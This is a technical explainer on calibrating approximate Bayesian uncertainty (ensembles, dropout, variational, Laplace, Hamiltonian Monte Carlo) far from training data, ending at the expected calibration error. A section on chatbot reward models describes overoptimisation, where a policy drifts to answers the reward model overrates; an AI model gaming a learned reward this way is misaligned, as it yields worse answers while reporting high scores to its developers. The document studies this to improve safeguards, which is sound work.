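# Calibration of approximate Bayesian uncertainty far from the training distribution

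## Calibration, kinds of uncertainty and kinds of shift

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a model's predictions can be trusted. A neural network that reads X-ray images gives a probability for each diagnosis, and a doctor who sees 95% beside a diagnosis would like to know how often such diagnoses are right. Ordinary networks give no reliable answer, so researchers have developed methods that attach an uncertainty to every prediction. Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starting values and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times with random units switched off. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of one fixed value for each. All of these methods rest on the idea that many different models fit the same training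 data, and that any one of them is unreliable where they disagree.

Uncertainty estimates matter most on inputs unlike the training data, where errors are likely and there are usually no labels to check against, and especially when a search procedure picks those inputs. Engineers often use a learned model to score candidates, such as molecules, robot plans or chatbot answers, and then search for the one that scores highest. Such a search tends to find candidates that the model scores too highly, which engineers could in principle detect with an uncertainty estimate.

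### Prior, posterior and the averaged prediction

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for the outcome and $w$ for the parameters of a network. With its parameters fixed, the network gives a predictive distribution $p(y \mid x, w)$, which is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. The Bayesian treatment begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that expresses how plausible each parameter setting is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into the posterior, given training data $D$:

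$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

A setting gets a high posterior weight if it was plausible beforehand and also gave the observed data a high probability. To predict, one averages over all settings by these weights:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This integral is Bayesian model averaging. Suppose only two settings were possible, with posterior weights 0.75 and 0.25, and they gave 90% and 30% chances of rain tomorrow. The averaged prediction is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%.

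*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that nobody can compute the integral for any but the simplest networks. Practitioners instead take a plain average over a handful of models, and methods differ in how they obtain those models. Under Bayes' rule, if two parameter settings give identical predictions on every training input, their relative weight stays exactly what the prior gave them, even if their predictions differ elsewhere.

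### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for the other probabilities she states. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single day. A forecaster can also be calibrated without being skilful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announced 30% every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

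Calibration also holds only for the population on which it was measured. Suppose a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, half of them with a west wind. It rained on 45 of the 50 west-wind days and 25 of the other 50. Her forecasts were calibrated over all 100 days, because it rained on 70 of them, but she should have forecast 90% on the west-wind days and 50% on the others. Someone who could choose when to bet against rain at her odds would profit by betting only on days without a west wind.

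Correct Bayesian inference does not guarantee calibration. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that a decision can be Bayes-optimal relative to a set of beliefs however poorly those beliefs match reality. Calibration requires a prior and model class that suit the world, and it has to be checked against outcomes.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

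Researchers usually divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. The division depends on the model used to analyse the situation. For example, a coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so part of that uncertainty would become epistemic.

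The standard way to put numbers on the division uses entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly in two:

$$H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{w}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big] + I(y; w \mid x, D)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much we expect to learn about the parameters from seeing the outcome, and is used as the epistemic uncertainty. For an ensemble, it is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions.

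If two networks in an ensemble both give a yes-or-no question a 50% chance of yes, the total uncertainty is one bit, the mean member entropy is one bit and the mutual information is zero. If one network is certain of yes and the other is certain of no, the averaged prediction is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but the mean member entropy is zero and the mutual information is one bit. For a numerical output, variance replaces entropy, and the epistemic part is the variance of the members' mean predictions. Both versions measure disagreement, meaning the spread of predictions across members on one input. When all members give the same distribution, disagreement is zero, whether that distribution is right or wrong.

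Several authors doubt that mutual information measures even disagreement well. Gillis and Trappenberg, drawing on work by Wimmer and colleagues, note that it can stay low when members give diffuse but different predictions. If one member gives three classes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, they rank the classes in opposite orders, but the mutual information is only about 0.1 bit. Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic" should mean. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) discusses a case like the two certain but contradictory networks above. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum there if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it means the number of models still considered possible, because only two remain.

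A more consequential objection is that more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although epistemic uncertainty is commonly described as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample. All training inputs lie in one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, but the model must predict a label in another region, where a hidden bit fixes the label. Any number of training examples leaves one bit of uncertainty, all of it mutual information, while a single observation from the other region removes it. If a small fraction $\eta$ of the training data comes from the other region, the number of samples needed grows as $1/\eta$. The construction is extreme, since real networks carry over something from one region to the next, but it shows that where the data come from matters, and that more data from the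 same region may not reduce the uncertainty.

### Two kinds of shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then used only on cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

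Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a bank that suddenly changes its loan policy, so that applicants with the same income and history now belong in a different class. The inputs may look the same as before, so nothing computed from the inputs and the old data can reveal the change. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), this makes concept shift the hardest kind, and any remedy must involve a later phase of learning, for instance from newly labelled examples. An uncertainty estimate is more likely to work under covariate shift, because models that agree on photographs can still disagree on cartoons.

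### Reward models and the search for high scores

The inputs that an optimiser seeks out are easiest to study in the training of chatbots. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they collect preferences: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model learns from these pairs to give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

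$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. A one-point lead for $y$ raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. We can check whether these probabilities are calibrated, as we would for a rain forecast, by counting how often people preferred the answer with the higher score.

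The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all the scores for a given prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Two reward models in an ensemble could therefore agree about every comparison and still give very different raw scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

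Once trained, the reward model becomes a target. The system that writes the answers is called the policy, and there are two common ways to push it towards high scores. Best-of-n leaves the policy as it is, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

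$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily this drift is penalized. Researchers take the KL divergence of best-of-n to be $\log n - (n-1)/n$, though Eisenstein and colleagues treat this formula as an upper bound. The formula gives about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

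Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of continued optimisation against a learned reward model. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller models on its choices and optimised against those. The gold score first rose and then fell while the learned score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from the initial policy, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

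*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. The paper tests the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned models of 0.6 to 4 billion, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only 1.4-fold. The fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest reward model they do not separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. The judge is again a model rather than a human. Still, the results show that the scope for optimisation grows very slowly with extra preference data.

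### Optimisation as a cause of shift

Some of the gap between score and quality would appear even without shift. If the learned score equals true quality plus independent noise, choosing high scores also favors answers with positive noise. Gao and colleagues work out the case where quality $X$ and noise $Z$ are normally distributed. An answer's expected quality above average is then its score above average multiplied by $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$. With equal variances, an answer that scores four points above average is expected to be two points better than average. Under this mechanism alone, quality would keep rising with the score, but it fell, so there must be another cause.

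Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the optimiser leaving the region that the preference data covered. Suppose that longer answers were always better among those that people compared. The reward model learns that length is good, and the optimiser then produces answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. This is covariate shift, because human judgement has not changed, and the optimisation itself caused it. The shift also tends to be towards answers that the reward model overestimates, because the optimiser moves towards high scores and some scores are high because they are overestimates. A shift from photographs to cartoons, by contrast, is unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary held-out data often scored answers differently when those answers came from a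 policy optimised in this way.

In theory, exact Bayesian inference would avoid this problem. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, suppose each answer's score is its true posterior mean, meaning its expected quality given all the comparisons. Then the average true quality equals the average score for every policy that uses those comparisons, however hard it optimises. Gains level off once the information in the data runs out, but they never turn into losses. The result assumes that the prior describes the world correctly and that the answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. No deployed reward model comes near these conditions, but the result implies that the problem comes from approximate averaging and the choice of prior, which methods for estimating uncertainty try to address.

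The usual remedy borrows their estimates directly. A KL penalty charges the policy for distance, even where the reward model is right and moving away would be an improvement. An uncertainty penalty charges for doubt instead:

$$r_{\text{pen}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \beta\, s(x,y)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean score across the ensemble, $s$ is the standard deviation of the members' scores and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models of this kind, uses the same expression as the lower bound of a confidence interval, with $\bar r + \beta s$ as the upper bound.

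Suppose three reward models score an ordinary answer 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and a strange one 1, 3 and 5. The strange answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2. With $\beta = 1$, the formula lowers its score to 1.0 and the ordinary answer's to 1.8, so the ordinary answer wins. Suppose the optimiser then finds another strange answer, equally bad, which the models score 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2. Its penalised score is 3.8, so it beats both of the others. All three models share this error, so the standard deviation does not reveal it.

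Good calibration on ordinary test data cannot show which of these two cases is typical, just as the forecaster's overall record did not help her on the days the gambler chose. We need to know whether, among the inputs that optimisation selects, the uncertainty is large exactly where the prediction is wrong.

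## How the methods estimate uncertainty, and what sets it where there are no data

Training data constrain a model only on inputs like those in the data. Elsewhere, the spread that a method reports must come from something else, such as the prior or the random initial weights. We can see this in a model with just two weights, where we can work out by hand what each method would report.

The model predicts $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the true weights are 2 and 1. In each of the 100 training examples, $x_1$ is either 1 or −1, $x_2$ is 0, and the label includes random noise with variance 1. We assume the noise happens to cancel, so the best fit is exactly $w_1 = 2$. The test input is $(0, 3)$, where the right answer is 3.

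The training data contain no information about $w_2$, because it always multiplies zero. If the prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, the posterior for $w_2$ after 100 examples is the same as its prior. With $\tau = 1$, the posterior puts $w_1$ at 1.98 ± 0.10 and $w_2$ at 0 ± 1, so the exact Bayesian prediction at $(0, 3)$ is 0 ± 3. The true value is one standard deviation away, which is about as well as a model with no relevant data can do, but the model does this well only because the prior was about right. If the prior for $w_2$ had a standard deviation of 0.1, exact inference would give 0 ± 0.3, and the true value would be ten standard deviations away.

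### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Each network outputs a probability distribution, and training minimises a proper scoring rule, meaning an error measure that is best on average when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. The usual loss for classifiers already qualifies. For numerical outputs, the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises

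$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

They recommend five networks by default, each of which trains on the whole dataset in its own random order. For classification, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities. For numerical outputs, its mean is the average $\mu_*$ of the members' means, and its variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m^2 - \mu_*^2\Big)$$

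The average of the members' own variances estimates the noise in the outcome, and the part in brackets measures their disagreement. On a toy curve with 20 training examples, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that learning the variance in this way gave better uncertainty estimates than the spread of ordinary point predictions. The uncertainty penalty for reward models uses only the spread of predictions.

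In the two-input model, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Since $x_2$ is always zero in the training data, $w_2$ stays at its random starting value in every member. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ensemble predicts 0 ± 0.3 at $(0, 3)$, where the true value is 3. With a standard deviation of 1, it predicts 0 ± 3, the same as the exact posterior with $\tau = 1$. Engineers normally choose the starting scale to make training run smoothly, so it would be a coincidence if it also matched a sensible belief about $w_2$.

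Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, makes things worse. The data don't constrain $w_2$, so every member ends with $w_2 = 0$ and predicts exactly 0. They have all reached the model's only MAP solution. Deep networks have many separate solutions that fit about equally well, so their ensembles don't collapse so completely, but weight decay still shrinks any variation that the data do not maintain. The ensemble of small reward heads in *RewardUQ* avoids this by pulling each head towards its own random starting weights instead of zero. In the two-input model this would preserve the starting spread, whether or not it was a good one.

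Another way to make members differ is bootstrapping, or bagging, which trains each one on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this hurt performance and noted that a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bootstrapping would not help with $w_2$ either, because every resampled example still has $x_2 = 0$. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) makes the same point about bootstrapping in general and adds a prior over the data, so that uncertainty remains in regions without data.

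### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step it switches off a random selection of units, and engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep it on. They run the trained network $T$ times on the same input, with a fresh random selection each time, and take the average output as the prediction. For a single numerical output, the variance is

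$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx v + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big)^2, \qquad v = \frac{2N\lambda}{p\,\ell^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\lambda$ the weight decay strength, $p$ the probability of keeping a unit and $\ell$ the prior's length-scale. The noise term $v$ is the same for every input, so only the spread of the runs can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

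The Bayesian justification for dropout relies on Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the KL divergence from a simple distribution over weights to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. The simple distribution sets each column of weights either to its trained values or to zero. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) objects that this distribution is only a mixture of isolated points (four for a model with two weights), whose probabilities depend on an arbitrary dropout rate.

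Suppose we apply dropout to the two-input model and keep each input with probability 0.9. The method includes weight decay, which shrinks $w_2$ to zero, so every run gives 0 at $(0, 3)$. At $(1, 0)$, which the training data cover well, the prediction depends on $w_1$. Its trained value is about 2, because training can only improve the fit on steps when the input is kept. Nine runs in ten therefore give 2 and the tenth gives 0, for a prediction of 1.8 ± 0.6. The reported uncertainty is large where 100 examples determine the answer and zero where there are no data. A real network would be less far off because it spreads its prediction over many units, but the dropout rate affects its uncertainty in the same way.

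Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that, at a fixed dropout rate, repeating every example in the dataset many times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They concede that the result is "somewhat contrived", but it exposes a real defect, since a posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. With a million examples in the two-input model, the exact posterior for $w_1$ would have a standard deviation of 0.001, while dropout's would still be 0.6. Foong, Burt and colleagues point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) that the Bayesian derivation requires weaker weight decay as the dataset grows, whereas the criticism assumes fixed weight decay. Weaker decay makes no difference in the two-input model, because the 0.6 comes from the dropout rate.

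Gal and Ghahramani's own evidence was more favourable. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then used them to predict values well beyond the end of the record. An ordinary network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. With dropout left on, the prediction was still absurd, but the uncertainty band around it was wide. The width of the band far from the data depended partly on the type of unit, a design choice unrelated to the measurements. For networks built from tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the band easier to see.

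### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of some simpler family of distributions. In the most common version, mean-field variational inference, every weight has its own independent normal distribution. Training adjusts a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters, to maximise

$$\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

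The sum rewards weights that fit the data, while the KL divergence penalises distance from the prior. A prediction is the average of the outputs from several sets of weights drawn from $q$.

This works perfectly on the two-input model. The distribution of $w_2$ has no effect on the fit, so the KL term moves it all the way to the prior, and the prediction at $(0, 3)$ is 0 ± 3. But this depends on the unseen direction coinciding with a single weight. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal in training, both 1 or both −1. The data then determine that the weights sum to 3, but not how the sum divides between them. With $\tau = 1$, the exact posterior predicts 4.5 ± 2.1 at $(0, 3)$, which is consistent with the true value of 3. Its two weights are strongly correlated, because if one is higher the other must be lower. Independent normal distributions can't represent this correlation, so the mean-field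 method makes both distributions narrow. It predicts 4.5 ± 0.3, which is five standard deviations from the true value.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary network trained with weight decay, whose weights are a MAP solution. It then computes the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from this solution. A sharp rise in some direction means that the data and prior together determine the weights well in that direction. The inverse of $H$ becomes the covariance of a normal distribution centred on the trained weights.

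Computing $H$ for all the weights of a large network is expensive, so practitioners often treat only the last layer in this way. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of features $z$, and the last layer computes the output $w^\top z$. The variance of the output is then

$$u^2 = z^\top H^{-1} z$$

In the two-input model the features are the inputs themselves, and with $\tau = 1$ the Hessian is diagonal with entries 101 and 1. The variance at $(0, 3)$ is therefore $3^2/1 = 9$, which gives a prediction of 0 ± 3. An ensemble of networks trained with the same weight decay gave 0 ± 0 because all its members reached the same solution. The Laplace approximation gets its variance from the flatness of the loss around that solution.

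*RewardUQ* applies this to reward models. A pretrained language model supplies the features, and each comparison between a preferred answer with features $z^+$ and a rejected one with features $z^-$ contributes to the Hessian:

$$H = \sum \sigma'\big(r^+ - r^-\big)\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

To save computation, the framework omits the factor $\sigma'$, as some earlier work did. Since $\sigma'$ is never more than 1/4, this gives each comparison at least four times the weight it has in the formula, so in directions with many comparisons the reported standard deviation is at most about half what it should be. In directions that no comparison covers, $\lambda$ alone sets the standard deviation. A feature vector that extends 3 units in such a direction has a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is 3 if $\lambda = 1$ and 0.3 if $\lambda = 100$. The estimate also depends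 on the features, so if the language model gives a strange answer much the same features as a familiar one, $u$ will be small however strange the answer is.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior itself instead of replacing it with a simpler distribution. We can picture the negative log posterior as a landscape with probable weights in the valleys, and the current weights as a ball on it. The sampler gives the ball a random push, simulates its movement using the gradient of the landscape, and then accepts or rejects the new position according to a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. After many repetitions, the sampled positions are distributed like the posterior, and averaging the predictions over them approximates Bayesian model averaging more closely the longer the sampler runs. In the two-input model, the sampled values of $w_2$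 would spread out according to the prior and give 0 ± 3.

The method takes a great deal of computation because each simulated step normally needs a gradient over the whole training set. Foong and colleagues used it as a reference for networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units, but did not run it on deeper ones because they could not be sure it had converged.

Even a perfect sampler would pass on any fault in the prior. A common choice is an independent normal distribution with variance 1 for every weight. Foong and colleagues note that in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this prior gives the output a standard deviation of about 1,000 before any data arrive, although the data normally have a scale of about 1. They divide the variance by the number of inputs to each layer to get a reasonable scale. This does not settle whether exact averaging predicts well under shift.

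With a prior standard deviation of 1, and leaving out the noise in the labels, the methods compare as follows on the original example.

| Method | At (1, 0), truth 2 | At (0, 3), truth 3 | What sets the spread at (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.98 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 3 | Prior |
| Mean-field variational inference | 1.98 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 3 | Prior |
| Laplace approximation | 1.98 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 3 | Prior, through weight decay |
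| Ensemble, starting spread 0.1 | 2 ± 0 | 0 ± 0.3 | Starting weights |
| Ensemble, starting spread 1 | 2 ± 0 | 0 ± 3 | Starting weights |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 1.98 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | Weight decay removes it |
| Monte Carlo dropout, keeping 90% | about 1.8 ± 0.6 | 0 ± 0 | Weight decay removes it |

### When disagreement reflects the training procedure

Young proves the ensemble result for linear models in general. The setting has more weights than training examples, labels without noise, and starting weights drawn independently with standard deviation $\alpha$. Gradient descent then fits the training data exactly, and the variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input $x$ is

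$$\alpha^2\,\|P_N x\|^2$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ that no combination of the training inputs can reproduce. For the input $(5, 3)$ in the example it is $(0, 3)$, because the data cover the first coordinate. If the true weights come from a normal prior with standard deviation $\tau$, the exact posterior variance is $\tau^2\|P_N x\|^2$. The two formulas differ only by the factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be as large or as small as one likes. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples, while varying the starting scale by a factor of about 300. The typical error was 1.9%, and the ensemble's variance matched the true posterior variance only where $\alpha$ happened to equal $\tau$.

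Under the formula, an ensemble's disagreement ranks inputs in the right order, provided the prior treats all directions alike, as the starting weights do. Only the overall scale of the disagreement is arbitrary. The multiplier $\beta$ in an uncertainty penalty could correct the scale, but choosing $\beta$ would require labelled examples from outside the training region, because inside it the disagreement is zero for any $\alpha$.

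Young's other result concerns training with a single best solution. It uses the earlier example, with coin-flip labels in one region and a hidden bit in the other, but the bit now makes a "yes" either 90% or 10% likely. The networks train on many such problems, each with its own hidden bit. Without information about the bit, a network minimises its loss by predicting 50%. All the members learn this prediction, and their disagreement goes to zero, while the true epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats (about half a bit). In Young's experiment, the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

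The 50% answer is well calibrated, so the networks are not overconfident about the outcome, but they lose the signal that an observation from the other region could resolve the uncertainty. The result applies most directly to models trained across many tasks, while an ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset is closer to the linear case. Young places practical ensembles somewhere between the two. In both cases, the formula for disagreement omits the true epistemic uncertainty. Osband and colleagues' randomised priors, which add a fixed random function to each ensemble member, are one attempt to include it.

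### Confidence that grows with distance

The two-input model outputs a number, but a classifier outputs probabilities, and these can approach certainty far from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear (plus a constant) within each. An input $x$ multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region, the gap between the scores of the leading class and any other class grows linearly with the multiplier, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1. This holds for almost every $x$, under a mild condition that practically any trained network meets.

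Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate classifiers, divides all the scores by a constant. It does not prevent overconfidence far from the training data, because the gap between scores keeps growing. If one class leads by 2 points at $x$, its probability in a two-class problem is 88%. At $10x$ the lead is about 20 points, and dividing the scores by 2 still gives a probability of 99.995%. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training points, give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data.

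The theorem implies that each ensemble member's confidence in some class approaches 100% far out in almost any direction. The average probability of a class then approaches the share of members that predict it, which is 80% if four of five do and 100% if all five do.

The theorem is limited in practice because pixels have minimum and maximum values, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also report that one can find high-confidence inputs within the allowed range.

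Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed how much of this a Bayesian last layer repairs. With two classes, and a normal distribution over the last layer's weights with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the probability of the leading class is approximately $\sigma(|s|)$, where

$$s(x) = \frac{\mu^\top z}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, z^\top \Sigma z}}$$

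As the input moves away from the training data, the features $z$ grow in proportion to the distance. The numerator and the square root in the denominator grow at the same rate, so their ratio levels off. Suppose that at some distance the score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and both grow in proportion from there. The confidence never exceeds 83%. If the standard deviation were 0.2 instead, the limit would be 99.99999%. Confidence is therefore guaranteed only to stay below 1, and how far below depends on the covariance. In the Laplace approximation, the confidence provably falls as the prior variance rises, and a prior variance near zero brings back the original network's overconfidence.

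They therefore had to choose the prior variance. Ordinary validation data lie close to the training data, so they could not tune it on those alone. They chose a value that kept confidence high on validation images and low on images of random noise. The test also used random noise, scaled up 100-fold. On four two-class image problems, the original networks gave this noise an average confidence of 98.8% to 100%, and the networks with a Laplace approximation on the last layer gave it 50.6% to 67.5%, where 50% is ideal. This shows that the approximation works on the kind of input they tuned it for. Its drawback was that average confidence also fell on real test images, from 99.9% to 79.4% on handwritten digits and from 94.5% to 66.7% on a pair of classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. The Laplace approximation does not move the boundary between the classes, so the networks still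 gave the same answers.

The theorems cover only two classes, and the results with more classes were mixed. For a network trained on ten classes of photographs, the last-layer method reduced confidence on distant noise from 98.7% to 17.4%. For a network trained on the ten handwritten digits, it left confidence at 99.9%, and an approximation over all the layers, which takes more computation, was needed to reduce it to 55.6%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proposed a non-Bayesian method that adds an extra class whose probability comes to dominate the others as the input moves away from the training data.

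### Confidence between clusters of data

An input can also be unfamiliar because it lies in a gap between groups of training examples. Foong and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on two separate clusters of points. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the uncertainty rose markedly in the gap. Exact inference is possible for an infinitely wide network because such a network is a Gaussian process, and it gave almost the same rise. With mean-field variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout, the uncertainty was as low in the gap as at the data.

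In dropout, when only the hidden units drop out, the output variance is a sum with one term per hidden unit, a constant times the square of that unit's output. A ReLU output is zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other, so its square is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the input. The variance is therefore convex too, and a convex function can't be higher between two points than at both of them. If the variance is low at both clusters, it must be low between them. For mean-field distributions, Foong and colleagues prove a weaker bound. Along certain line segments, such as those through the origin, the variance at any point can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends. These limits come from the shape of the approximating distributions, so changing the prior or optimiser can't remove them.

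With two or more hidden layers the limits disappear in principle, because both families of distributions can then match any continuous mean and variance. In experiments by Foong and colleagues, though, training did not find such solutions. Both methods often understated the standard deviation in the gap by a factor of ten, and adding layers did not help. When they started training from a distribution with the correct uncertainty in the gap, optimisation removed it, which suggests that the variational objective is partly responsible.

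They then tried active learning, in which the model chooses which examples to label next, here those with the highest variance. The data came from a simulated naval propulsion system, with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. Each model started with five labelled examples and chose 50 more. The infinitely wide network reached a test error of 0.04, against 0.12 when the examples were chosen at random. The mean-field network with one hidden layer reached 0.94, against 0.15 for random choices. Always predicting the average would have scored about 1. The mean-field network had picked too many examples from the outlying clusters and ignored those nearer the centre. With four hidden layers, mean-field inference and dropout did about as well as random selection, while exact inference for an infinitely wide network still cut the error to a third of what random selection gave.

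These are low-dimensional regression problems, where gaps between clusters are easy to find, and Foong and colleagues say their results matter most there. They also cite Farquhar and colleagues, who argue from image classification benchmarks and comparisons of weight distributions that the mean-field assumption becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper. The two groups measured different things. A network can classify ordinary images well with a poor approximation to its posterior, because most test images lie close to the training data. The active learning experiment, however, depended on the variance at unseen inputs, which the model selected because their variance was high.

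## Measuring calibration far from the training data

Comparing the methods on real networks requires a score for their uncertainty estimates. The common scores all compare predictions with labelled outcomes, and each fails to detect some faults.

### Scores and what they miss

The most widely used score is the expected calibration error (ECE). Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, give the standard recipe. Sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by stated confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each bin:

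$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

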